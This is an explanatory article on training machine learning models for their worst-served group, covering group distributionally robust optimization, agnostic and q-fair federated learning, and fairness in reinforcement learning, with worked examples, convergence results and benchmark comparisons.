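# Training for the worst-off group: what supervised and federated learning show about fair reinforcement learning

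## What does it mean to train for the worst-off group?

In worst-group training, developers judge a machine learning model by its results on the group it serves worst, instead of by its average results, as is usual. Researchers have worked on this approach since about 2018, mostly for predictors, which are programs that take data about a case and return a guess, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia or which word a typist wants next. The idea also applies to programs that act on people over time, such as one that assigns passengers to taxis, but far fewer researchers have tried it there.

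### Averages and groups

A predictor learns from examples that come with the right answer, called the label. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. In its simplest form, it is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, so the average loss is the error rate. Most training uses a smoother form that also depends on the predictor's confidence. This loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the right answer, so it is about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and about 2.3 for 10%. Training adjusts the predictor's internal numbers, called parameters, until the loss on the examples is low.

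A million examples produce a million losses, and the developer has to combine them into one number. The standard choice is the mean. Training to minimize the mean is called average-loss training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM) in textbooks.

The trouble starts when the examples fall into groups. A group here is any set of people or data points whose loss developers measure together. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, work with hospital data and put patients in the same group if they had the same combination of medical tests. Write $p_g$ for the share of the data that comes from group $g$, and $L_g(f)$ for the average loss of model $f$ on that group. Average-loss training then looks for the model that solves

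$$\min_f \sum_g p_g \, L_g(f).$$

In the hospital, the shares $p_g$ reflect how often doctors ordered each combination of tests while the data were being collected, not a judgment about whose errors matter more. Konti and colleagues point out that the sum can be low while some group does badly. For example, if a group makes up 1% of the data and its loss is ten times everyone else's, its higher loss raises the average by only 9%.

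In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a model that reads chest X-rays, on five collections of images from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. On 666 images that three radiologists had also read, the model matched or beat the radiologists at detecting three conditions, including fluid around the lungs. Yet it missed illness more often in women, in patients aged 18 to 40 and in Black patients, and the gaps were wider than the radiologists'. In the Spanish collection, the rate of missed cases differed between women and men by more than five percentage points for 31 of the 48 findings examined.

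Small numbers alone do not explain this, since women supplied nearly half of the images in the largest collection. Yang and colleagues suggest that a possible cause is the demographic information the model extracts from the images. The model can predict a patient's age and race far better than radiologists can. They also found that on the "no finding" label, groups with more missed illness tended to have fewer false alarms. So the worst-served group depends on which mistakes the loss counts, and someone has to decide that before worst-group training can begin.

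### Ninety people and ten

Suppose a developer serves a hundred people, ninety in one group and ten in another, and can choose between two models. The loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.

| | Mistakes among the 90 | Mistakes among the 10 | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 18 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Average-loss training picks A, which makes 15 mistakes in all against 21 for B. But A is wrong about six of the ten people in the small group, which is worse than a coin toss if the question is a yes-or-no one. The worst-group loss is the largest of the groups' average losses, and by that measure B wins, 0.30 to 0.60. The switch from A to B spares three people in the small group a mistake and inflicts one on nine more people in the large group. That is the price, and the whole ethical dispute is about whether to pay it. (There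 would be no dispute if a third model were better than both for everyone. The two criteria only pull apart when no available model is best for each group.)

A's lower average loss also depends on the 90/10 split. If the small group made up more than a quarter of the population, B would have the lower average loss too. This gives a second reason, unrelated to fairness, to use the worst-group criterion. A developer who does not know what mix of people the model will later serve can say only that A's average loss will be between 0.10 and 0.60, and B's between 0.20 and 0.30. This is why the main method is called group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. It trains a model to minimize worst-group loss over groups fixed in advance.

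In this literature, "average" can also mean an average in which every group counts the same, whatever its size. Manoj and Patel (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights*, call this the "utilitarian" objective and compare it with the worst-group objective, which they call "egalitarian". On the equal-weight average, A scores 0.35 and B scores 0.25, so B does better even though this average gives the worst group no extra weight. A big enough gain for a well-served group can still make up for a loss to a badly served one.

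Those words come from moral philosophy and economics, where people usually speak of utility, which they want to be large, and not of loss. If utility is just negative loss, $U_g = -L_g$, the two ways of speaking describe one problem:

$$\min_f \max_g L_g(f) \quad \text{is the same as} \quad \max_f \min_g U_g(f).$$

The version on the right is the max-min objective, which maximizes the smallest utility. In social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's interests into one ranking, it is the egalitarian rule. The rule ignores differences in how everyone but the worst-off fares. In the example, a third model with 27 mistakes among the ninety and 3 among the ten would tie with B, since both have a worst-group loss of 0.30, even though the third model is worse for the ninety and no better for the ten. Leximin, a refinement of the rule, breaks such ties by comparing the next worst-off.

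Someone might want the max-min rule because it gives absolute priority to the worst-off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, this idea entered economics largely through the philosopher John Rawls. It forbids imposing a serious loss on a few people who are already badly off in exchange for small gains for many. Others prefer to maximize the sum. Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that max-min leads to absurd decisions. In his own test, an impartial observer with an equal chance of becoming anyone would choose the highest average, and therefore model A.

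### Clients

Federated learning is a way for many parties to train one shared model without handing over their data. *Federated Learning in Practice*, by Daly, Eichner and colleagues at Google (2024), dates it to around 2016. The parties, called clients, may be phones or whole institutions. In a typical round of training, a central server sends the current model to some of the clients. Each one trains the model a little further on its own data and sends back only the changes to the parameters. The server averages these changes into a new shared model and starts the next round. Google has trained next-word prediction for its phone keyboard this way, and Apple and Meta have also built production systems.

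In federated learning, each client can be treated as a group because it has its own data and its own loss. The averaging problem arises here too, because clients' data differ, sometimes a great deal. Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) warn in *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* that a shared model can marginalize some clients and discourage them from taking part. For example, if the server weights clients by how much data they hold, a phone owner who types little, in an unusual dialect, has almost no influence on the keyboard model. Agnostic federated learning (AFL) addresses this problem by minimizing the loss on the worst possible mixture of the clients' data, while q-fair federated learning (q-FFL) raises client losses to a power so that clients with higher losses count more.

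Both of these differ from making everyone's results equal, which *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) describes as the dominant notion of fair performance in the field. Under that notion, one model is fairer than another if its performance varies less across clients, so a model that gets 60% of cases wrong in both of the groups above would be perfectly fair. Under the max-min objective, it would score no higher than A.

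In a phone network, the worst-served client is close to being the worst-served person, because a phone usually has one owner. But a larger group's loss is an average over its members, so it can hide a badly served person, just as the average over everyone can hide a badly served group.

### Policies

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to act. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) describes the standard setup. The agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. It learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in the long run. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that chooses an action in each situation.

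Textbook reinforcement learning has a single stream of rewards. When the actions affect several people, each person can have a separate stream. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, model a taxi platform with data from New York City. When a driver takes a passenger, the driver's reward is a share of the fare minus the cost of driving; when the platform sends the driver somewhere empty, the reward is only the cost, as a negative number. The value of a policy $\pi$ for driver $n$ is the expected total of these rewards,

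$$V_n(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_{n,t}\right],$$

where $r_{n,t}$ is the driver's reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The traditional objective is the policy with the largest sum of values (plus the platform's own revenue, if the model includes it). Max-min reinforcement learning over people would look for

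$$\max_\pi \min_n V_n(\pi),$$

the policy whose worst-off person has the highest value. The two can differ for the same reason as before. A dispatcher that maximizes the sum may keep giving the profitable trips to the same drivers.

However, Tu and colleagues prove that if all the drivers are interchangeable, with the same opportunities and the same odds at the start, then a policy that maximizes the total and treats drivers alike also maximizes the lowest value. This is because randomly shuffling the drivers' roles makes every driver's expected reward equal to the average. The sum and the max-min rule therefore conflict only when people differ in some way that matters, in where they start or in what they need. Value here is an expectation, so two drivers with equal prospects count as equally well off even if one of them has a terrible year.

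The mathematics doesn't specify what a person's reward should measure. Income is a natural starting point for a taxi driver, but an AI system that deals with people in general needs a broader measure. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose power, meaning how many different goals a person could attain. Someone who could bring about any one of eight goals for certain has a power of $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. When Heitzig and Potham combine these scores across people, they give much more weight to the least powerful, but not all of it, as max-min would. Their proposal is so far theoretical, and they have worked through it for stylized situations.

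### From predictors to policies

Researchers have experimented with the worst-group objective for years in supervised learning, which trains predictors on labeled examples, and in federated learning, but there are few such experiments in reinforcement learning. Reuel and Ma called the understanding of fairness in reinforcement learning "nascent" in 2024, and Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, still found work on sequential decisions relatively limited compared with work on supervised learning. Some of the existing reinforcement learning work uses the method without its moral purpose. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the groups are sets of language model prompts sorted by difficulty, not groups of people.

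Anyone who wants to know how max-min reinforcement learning over people would turn out therefore has to rely on the older work on supervised and federated learning. Some of its lessons probably transfer, because in both cases the developer maximizes the smallest of several averages and has to estimate each one from limited data. But a predictor normally learns from a fixed set of examples, whereas a policy affects what data will come in next. Lee and colleagues give the example of a bank, which never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. The bank may know least about the people whom lenders have excluded in the past, and it will not learn more if it keeps refusing them.

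## How does group distributionally robust optimization work?

The max-min objective is harder to train for than an average loss. An average loss changes smoothly as the parameters change, and a developer can lower it by working through the examples one at a time. With the max-min objective, the group with the largest loss may change from one training step to the next, and identifying it takes a pass over every group's data. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, proposed a way around these problems for neural networks, and most later work on group DRO starts from their version.

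### The worst mixture is a single group

Their objective is meant for a developer who doesn't know what mix of people the model will later serve. If there are $m$ groups, and $q_g$ is the unknown future share of group $g$, the developer prepares for the least favorable shares:

$$\min_f \; \sup_{q \in \Delta_m} \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g \, L_g(f).$$

Here $\Delta_m$ is the set of all possible lists of shares, each made up of $m$ numbers that are at least zero and add up to one. The supremum (sup) is the highest value the sum can reach over those lists. With three groups, the possible shares form a triangle, and each corner represents a population made up of only one group. The general name for this shape, with any number of groups, is a simplex.

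This looks like a search over infinitely many mixtures, but only the corners matter. Once the model is fixed, the groups' losses are fixed numbers, and the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of them. A weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, and it equals that number when all the weight is there. Take model A from the example of the ninety people and the ten, with losses of 0.10 and 0.60. If the small group's share is $q$, the loss on the mixture is $0.10 + 0.50q$, a straight line that peaks at $q = 1$. Therefore

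$$\sup_{q \in \Delta_m} \sum_g q_g L_g(f) = \max_g L_g(f),$$

and a developer who prepares for the worst mixture is minimizing the worst-group loss. The objective only covers changes in the mix, though. If next year's older patients differ from the older patients in the training data, it offers them no protection.

Group distributionally robust optimization is a form of distributionally robust optimization, an older and broader method. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues) traces the broader method to Scarf's 1958 work on an inventory problem. In machine learning, it usually means training a model to perform well on every distribution within some chosen distance of the training data. That definition doesn't involve groups, so the worst of these distributions may put extra weight on whichever examples the model gets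 most wrong, including mislabeled ones and hard cases from groups that do well overall.

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained a model on bird pictures to minimize the average loss over the fifth of examples with the highest loss. The pictures included one small group on which models do badly when trained to minimize average loss over all examples. At any given time, that group made up only 1% to 10% of the examples the method emphasized.

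Earlier work than that of Sagawa and colleagues also used groups to narrow the set of distributions. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) showed that preparing for all nearby distributions can produce the same classifier as average-loss training, and proposed adding group structure to avoid this. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) trained language models to handle bad mixtures of topics, such as news and restaurant reviews.

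### One round of training

The training algorithm keeps two things and updates both as it goes: the model's parameters and a list of weights, one for each group. The weights add up to one and normally start out equal. In each round, the algorithm

1. picks a group at random, with the same chance for every group whatever its size, and draws an example from it;
2. computes the model's loss on that example and multiplies the group's weight by $e^{\eta \times \text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a small number that the developer chooses;
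3. divides all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again;
4. changes the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss on the example (a gradient step), with the size of the change multiplied by the group's new weight.

Suppose there are three groups, $\eta$ is 0.1, and the first example drawn is from group C. The model gave the right answer a probability of 10%, so the loss is 2.3 and the multiplier is $e^{0.23} \approx 1.26$.

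| Group | Weight before | After multiplying | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.307 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.307 |
| C | 0.333 | 0.420 | 0.386 |

The gradient step on C's example is now about 16% larger than with equal weights. If the next example comes from A and the model's loss on it is only 0.1, A's multiplier is 1.01 and the group weights barely change.

One round changes the weights only a little, but the effect compounds. If C's loss stayed at 2.3 and the others' at 0.1, C would have 82% of the weight after 30 rounds, ten for each group. In practice, C's loss should fall as training puts more weight on its examples, and C's weight then stops growing relative to the others. If the emphasis on C starts to raise group A's loss, A's weight begins to catch up.

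There is a more obvious method, which is to find the group with the highest loss at each step and train on that group alone. Sagawa and colleagues avoided it because it is unstable. A loss estimated from a few examples is noisy, and the choice of group can jump back and forth, whereas the weights reflect the whole history of losses. (At the other extreme, setting $\eta$ to zero keeps the weights equal forever. The algorithm then just trains on the average in which every group counts the same.)

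### How fast it converges

Sagawa and colleagues proved that the procedure approaches the best possible worst-group loss if the loss is convex. A loss is convex if averaging the parameters of two models never gives a loss higher than the average of the two models' losses. This rules out landscapes with several separate valleys, where training may settle in the wrong one. Soma, Gatmiry and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, write the guarantee in a compact form. After $T$ rounds, take the model whose parameters are the averages over all the rounds. Its worst-group loss exceeds the lowest achievable one, in expectation, by at most a constant times

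$$m\sqrt{\frac{G^2D^2 + M^2\log m}{T}}.$$

$G$ is a limit on how steeply the loss can change with the parameters, $D$ is the width of the parameters' allowed range, and $M$ is the largest possible loss. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds, and doubling the number of groups at the same error takes somewhat more than that because of the logarithm.

The proof assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have, so it doesn't cover the experiments the method is known for. The analysis also assumes that the developer can draw new examples from every group at will, which, as Zhang and colleagues point out, may not be possible in practice. A developer with only 56 pictures of a group can only reuse those 56, so the guarantee applies to the loss on those pictures and not to the loss on new pictures of the group.

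The factor $m$ in front of the square root comes from drawing the groups with equal probability. Each round gives information about only one group, so the algorithm has to scale it up by $m$ to represent all of them, which also scales up the noise. Soma and colleagues instead draw each group with a probability equal to its current weight. Badly served groups then come up more often, and the gradient step no longer needs scaling. This cuts the error by a factor of about $\sqrt{m}$, so reaching a given accuracy takes roughly $m$ times fewer examples. The reduction is modest for four groups but large for a thousand phones. Soma and colleagues proved that no algorithm limited to such draws can improve on their rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

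Zhang and colleagues found a gap in the proof in the first version of Soma and colleagues' paper. The proof compared the trained model against group weights chosen in advance, but which group ends up worst off depends on how training goes. Zhang and colleagues gave an equally fast algorithm with a proof that closes the gap, and the January 2025 revision of Soma and colleagues' paper includes a variant with this stronger guarantee.

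Training can be faster when the training set is fixed. *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that occasionally computes the exact gradient over all the data and uses it to correct the noisy gradients in between. The computation it needs grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error the developer will accept. But it also grows with the square root of the number of examples per group, so the algorithm is faster only when $\varepsilon$ is small. For four groups with 10,000 examples each, that means below about 0.01, ignoring constant factors. A group's average loss over 10,000 examples is uncertain by about that much, so the extra precision mostly fits the sample more exactly than the sample represents the group.

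Carmon and Hausler, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration*, had developed another accelerated method for convex losses, although Yu and colleagues note that its inner searches require a lot of computation. In 2026 Manoj and Patel added an algorithm for linear regression. None of this theory extends to neural networks, but Soma and colleagues' algorithms also did better than the original in a test on a neural network.

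To make the method steadier, Soma and colleagues recommend shrinking the step sizes over time and consider capping the weight of any one group. With ten groups and a cap of one third, for example, the developer minimizes the average loss of the three worst-served groups, which prevents a single outlier group from dominating the training. The same family of objectives includes leximin, in which the developer ranks the groups from worst to best and gives each rank far more weight than the next.

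### Fixed weights

Group DRO ends up giving some groups more weight than others. Why can't a developer choose those weights at the start and then train in the ordinary way?

If the losses are convex, ordinary training with the right group weights can find the model with the lowest worst-group loss. Słowik and Bottou (2022) prove this with a short geometric argument in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*. No small change to that model's parameters can lower every group's loss, because it would then lower the largest loss too. This means that for some set of weights, the groups' weighted gradients sum to zero. The weighted loss is therefore flat at that point, and a convex loss has its minimum wherever it is flat. Ordinary training with those weights would find the same model, or another with the same weighted loss.

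But nobody knows the weights beforehand. Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, and the losses of two groups are $\theta^2$ and $4(1-\theta)^2$. The worst-group loss is lowest where the two losses are equal, at $\theta = 2/3$, and both groups then have a loss of 0.44. Weights of 2/3 on the first group and 1/3 on the second give the same solution. Equal weights lead to $\theta = 0.8$ and leave the first group with a loss of 0.64. So even in the convex case, the online algorithm is useful because it finds the weights during training.

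If the loss is not convex, there may be no fixed group weights for which minimizing the weighted loss gives the model with the lowest worst-group loss. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two equally common data points, each its own group. A compromise model has a loss of 0.6 on both points. Two specialized models each have a loss of 1.0 on one point and a low loss on the other, taken here to be zero for simplicity. The compromise has the lower worst-group loss, 0.6 against 1.0. But under any fixed weights, one of the points has at least half the weight, and the model that specializes in it has a weighted loss of at most 0.5. The compromise's weighted loss is always 0.6, so minimizing the weighted loss always selects a specialist. This could not happen with a convex loss, because averaging the two specialists' parameters would produce a model with a loss of at most 0.5 on both points.

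The example shows that the two objectives differ, but not that group DRO finds the compromise in practice. Słowik and Bottou point out that algorithms which alternate between adjusting the group weights and taking gradient steps can miss this kind of solution, because for any given weights the steps lead away from it. They suspect that the problem is often absent in very large networks, but say that this needs more evidence.

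### Birds, celebrities and sentence pairs

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets that have since become standard. In each one, an easy clue predicts the label for most examples but points to the wrong label for the rest. This link between clue and label is called a spurious correlation, and each group is one combination of label and clue.

In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures that researchers made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. In the training set, about 95% of waterbirds appear against water and about 95% of landbirds appear against land. The smallest of the four groups, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training pictures.

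CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict whether the person is blond. In the training data, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 photographs out of about 163,000.

The third dataset, MultiNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. According to counts in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), 76% of the pairs with a word like "no" or "never" in the second sentence are contradictions, so a model can label most of these pairs correctly just by looking for such words. The smallest of the six groups consists of the 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence contains one of these words but follows from the first.

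Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with average-loss training and with upweighting, which here means fixed weights that make every group count the same. They tuned all three, including the strength of the regularization, without which much of group DRO's advantage disappears on new data. These were the founding results of 2019, given as accuracy on the worst-served group in data the models had not seen:

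| | Average-loss training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On CelebA, where the task is a yes-or-no question, average-loss training was right about fewer than half of the people in its worst group. Group DRO raised that to almost nine in ten. It lowered average accuracy only slightly. Liu and colleagues report averages of 93.5%, 92.9% and 81.4% for group DRO on the three datasets, compared with 97.3%, 95.6% and 82.4% for average-loss models that they trained themselves. Their average-loss model for Waterbirds also got 72.6% on its worst group, nine points more than in the table, so part of the original gain on Waterbirds reflects a weak baseline.

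Most of the improvement on the two image datasets came from upweighting alone. Group DRO beat upweighting by 3.4 points on Waterbirds, but when Idrissi and colleagues reran the comparison, repeated runs of group DRO on that dataset varied by about as much. On MultiNLI, upweighting did slightly worse than average-loss training, while group DRO gained 11 points and kept a clear lead over upweighting in the rerun. This is possibly because the smallest group in MultiNLI is not the one with the lowest accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' average-loss model, the lowest accuracy was 67.9%, for pairs with a negation word where the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. The smallest group scored 80.4%. Weights based on size treat these two groups alike, whereas group DRO can move weight to the one with the higher loss.

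On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with only one fixed weighting, and another might have done as well. Their result therefore does not show that the two-point example occurs in real data.

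## How do agnostic and q-fair federated learning protect the worst-served client?

In federated learning, the developer never sees the data and has limited control over whose data shape the model. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) notes that phones usually train only under certain conditions, such as while charging and on Wi-Fi. People who plug in their phones every night therefore contribute more to a keyboard model than people who share a charger, though both groups use the finished keyboard.

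Ordinary federated training in effect assumes that future users will resemble the pooled data. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) proposed dropping that assumption in *Agnostic Federated Learning*. They also considered companies that buy predictions from a cloud service but have no training data or won't share it. Such a company's cases may resemble any mixture of the data the service trained on.

### The worst mixture of clients

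Write $L_k(w)$ for the loss on client $k$'s data of a model with parameters $w$, and $\lambda_k$ for that client's unknown share of future use. Agnostic federated learning (AFL) looks for

$$\min_w \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \sum_k \lambda_k L_k(w),$$

where $\Lambda$ is the set of mixtures that the developer considers possible. If $\Lambda$ contains every mixture, this is the group DRO objective with clients in place of groups, and only the worst-served client's loss counts. A developer who knows more about the future users can choose a smaller set and give up less average performance.

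Mohri and colleagues describe training as a game in which the learner chooses the parameters to make the loss small and an opponent chooses the mixture to make it large. Their algorithm updates the parameters and the mixture in turn, much as group DRO's does. The main difference is that group DRO multiplies the mixture weights, whereas AFL adds to them and then moves to the nearest mixture in $\Lambda$. AFL has a similar guarantee for convex losses.

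A small example from the paper shows the outcome of the game. Two clients have equal amounts of data, and the model has no way to distinguish one case from another, so it assigns the same probability $h$ to the label 1 in every case. Client 1's labels are all 1, while client 2's are half 1 and half 0.

Three quarters of the pooled labels are 1, so average-loss training picks $h = 3/4$. Client 1's loss is then $\log(4/3)$, about 0.29, and client 2's is

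$$\tfrac12 \log\tfrac43 + \tfrac12 \log 4 = \log\tfrac{4}{\sqrt3} \approx 0.84.$$

AFL picks $h = 1/2$, which gives both clients a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. Nature has put all the weight on client 2, whose labels are coin tosses, so $1/2$ is the best guess. Moving weight to client 1 would not raise the loss, because the two clients' losses are equal.

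The price is high. Client 2's loss falls by 0.14 while client 1's rises by 0.41, and client 1's perfectly predictable data no longer affect the model at all. Nor does client 2 get fewer wrong answers. A model that always guesses 1 is wrong about half of client 2's cases, and no other model that sees only this information can do better. What client 2 gains is a model that isn't overconfident. Whether that is worth anything depends on the use, so the choice of loss matters as much here as the choice of objective. (If the developer could rule out client 2 ever making up more than three quarters of the use, AFL would choose $h = 0.625$ instead, with losses of 0.47 and 0.73.)

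### Good intentions

Mohri and colleagues call the kind of fairness their objective leads to "good-intent fairness". The developer tries to minimize the largest loss of any client or protected class, so that none is left with a higher loss for the sake of a lower average. Like any max-min rule, good-intent fairness does not require equal losses.

As its name implies, good-intent fairness does not correct bias already in the data, because the loss measures only how well a model reproduces the labels it receives. Suppose the doctors at one hospital have often overlooked pneumonia in women and recorded the patients as healthy. A model that overlooks the same patients will have a low loss at that hospital, so AFL will not correct the error. Giving the hospital more weight would even make the model reproduce the doctors' errors more closely.

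### From network links to losses

In AFL, a developer who wants to give a badly served client more weight, but not all the weight, can do so only indirectly, by restricting $\Lambda$. *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) takes an adjustable parameter for this from research on communication networks, where engineers have long had to divide capacity among users.

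In a network of two links in a row, each link can carry one unit of traffic. One user sends data across both links, and two others use one link each. The total is largest, at 2 units, if the long-distance user gets nothing. Under the max-min rule, everyone gets half a unit and the total drops to 1.5. The α-fairness family of rules covers these two allocations and those in between. It maximizes the sum over users of $x^{1-\alpha}/(1-\alpha)$, or of $\log x$ when $\alpha = 1$, where $x$ is what a user receives. With $\alpha = 0$, only the total matters. With $\alpha = 1$, the long-distance user gets a third of a unit and the others get two thirds each. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the allocation approaches max-min.

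Li and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had used α-fairness to change a training objective in machine learning. Since a model has losses and not utilities, they turned the formula around. Their objective, q-fair federated learning (q-FFL), is

$$\min_w \sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1} \, L_k(w)^{q+1},$$

where $p_k$ is the client's share of the data. At $q = 0$ this is the ordinary average. As $q$ goes to infinity, the largest loss dominates the sum and the objective approaches AFL's. For the two models that served ninety people and ten, the change comes at exactly $q = 1$. Model A, with losses of 0.10 and 0.60, and model B, with 0.20 and 0.30, have the same score there. Below 1 the objective prefers A, and above 1 it prefers B.

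The effect on training is easiest to see in the gradient, which is

$$\sum_k p_k \, L_k(w)^q \, \nabla L_k(w).$$

Q-fair federated learning multiplies each client's usual gradient by that client's loss to the power $q$. If two clients have losses of 0.2 and 0.8, the second gets 4 times the weight of the first at $q = 1$ and $4^5 = 1{,}024$ times at $q = 5$.

Applied to AFL's two-client example, q-FFL gives these results:

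| Objective | Probability for label 1 | Client 1's loss | Client 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ($q = 0$) | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| q-FFL, $q = 1$ | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| q-FFL, $q = 5$ | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| AFL | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Going from the average to $q = 1$ raises client 1's loss by about 0.11 and lowers client 2's by about 0.08. The last step, from $q = 5$ to AFL, raises client 1's loss by another 0.17 and lowers client 2's by less than 0.02. Someone who gives the worst-off absolute priority would still take that step. Most other people would probably stop earlier, which they can do in q-FFL by choosing a finite $q$.

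The two-client case is special, however, because a large $q$ easily puts nearly all the weight on one client. Suppose that a thousand phones have equal amounts of data, 999 of them with a loss of 0.7 and one with a loss of 0.8. At $q = 5$, the worst-served phone gets about twice the weight of any other, which is still only 0.2% of the total. AFL's opponent would put all the weight on that phone. So q-FFL mainly protects clients that are numerous or have losses several times larger than the others'. It does little for a single client that is only slightly worse off, but it also makes it harder for a single client with garbled data to dominate the training.

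### One round of q-FedAvg

In FedAvg, the standard algorithm for federated learning, the server averages the models that clients send back. Li and colleagues' q-FedAvg adapts it to the new objective. Before training, the developer finds a step size $s$ that works for the ordinary average. Each round then goes as follows.

1. The server picks some clients at random, with a probability proportional to how much data they have, and sends them the current model $w$.
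2. Each client computes the loss $L_k$ of this model on its own data. It then trains the model for a while in the ordinary way and ends up with new parameters $w_k$.
3. The client divides the change by the step size, $d_k = (w - w_k)/s$, which serves as a rough stand-in for its gradient, and multiplies the result by $L_k^q$.
4. It also computes a number that limits how far the server should move,
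$$a_k = \frac{L_k^q}{s} + q \, L_k^{q-1} \lVert d_k \rVert^2.$$
5. The server adds up what it has received and sets the new model to
$$w - \frac{\sum_k L_k^q \, d_k}{\sum_k a_k}.$$

At $q = 0$ the powers of the loss drop out, and the last line gives the plain average of the clients' models, as in FedAvg. At larger $q$, if the second term of $a_k$ is small, the new model is an average weighted by $L_k^q$. The clients with losses of 0.2 and 0.8 would have weights of 20% and 80% at $q = 1$, and of 0.1% and 99.9% at $q = 5$.

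Step 5 includes a division because no fixed step size would work throughout training. Early on, a client's loss might be 2.3, and at $q = 5$ the method multiplies its gradient by about 64. When the loss has fallen to 0.2, the factor is 0.00032, about 200,000 times smaller. A step size small enough for the first round would later bring training almost to a halt, and one that suits the later rounds would make the first updates far too large. Raising a loss to a power also makes it curve more sharply where it is steep, and the second term in $a_k$ shortens the step there. Li and colleagues derived the formula from a bound on this curvature. With it, a developer can compare several values of $q$ after tuning the step size only once.

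### Sensors, tweets and plays

Li and colleagues tested q-FFL on four datasets, one of them synthetic. In Vehicle, the clients were 23 roadside sensors, and the model classified vehicles into two types. In Sent140, the clients were 1,101 Twitter accounts, and the model classified tweets as positive or negative. In Shakespeare, the clients were 31 characters from the plays, and the model predicted the next letter of their lines. The table gives accuracy on new data for $q = 0$ and for the chosen $q$, both on average and for the tenth of clients with the lowest accuracy.

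| Dataset | Chosen $q$ | Average accuracy | Worst tenth of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1 | 80.8% → 79.0% | 18.8% → 31.1% |
| Vehicle | 5 | 87.3% → 87.7% | 43.0% → 69.9% |
| Sent140 | 1 | 65.1% → 66.5% | 15.9% → 23.0% |
| Shakespeare | 0.001 | 51.1% → 52.1% | 39.7% → 42.1% |

The Vehicle result is the most impressive. Accuracy on the worst-served sensors rose from worse than chance to about 70%, while the best-served tenth lost less than two points and the average stayed the same within the error bars. There are only 23 sensors, so a tenth is two or three of them. Evidently a model could serve the worst-off sensors much better without serving the others much worse, but training on average loss doesn't favor such a model.

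The other rows are weaker evidence. On Shakespeare, a $q$ of 0.001 is so close to zero that a client with twice the loss of another gets only 0.07% more weight. That seems unlikely to have caused the gain of 2.4 points, which is about as large as the variation between runs. On Sent140, the average account has about 50 tweets, and about five of them are held out for testing. Even if the model were equally accurate for every account, at 65%, chance alone would leave some accounts with only one or two correct answers out of five, and the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 28%. Some of the accounts that scored worst may therefore not have been badly served.

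Average accuracy held up well in these tests, but Li and colleagues recommend considering overall accuracy when choosing $q$, and they used different values for different datasets. Other researchers found a clearer drop in accuracy. In *Federated Learning with Fair Averaging* (2021), they split CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, among 100 clients. q-FedAvg with $q = 5$ lowered average accuracy from 46.9% to 45.3%, and accuracy for the best-served 5% of clients fell from 69.3% to 63.6%.

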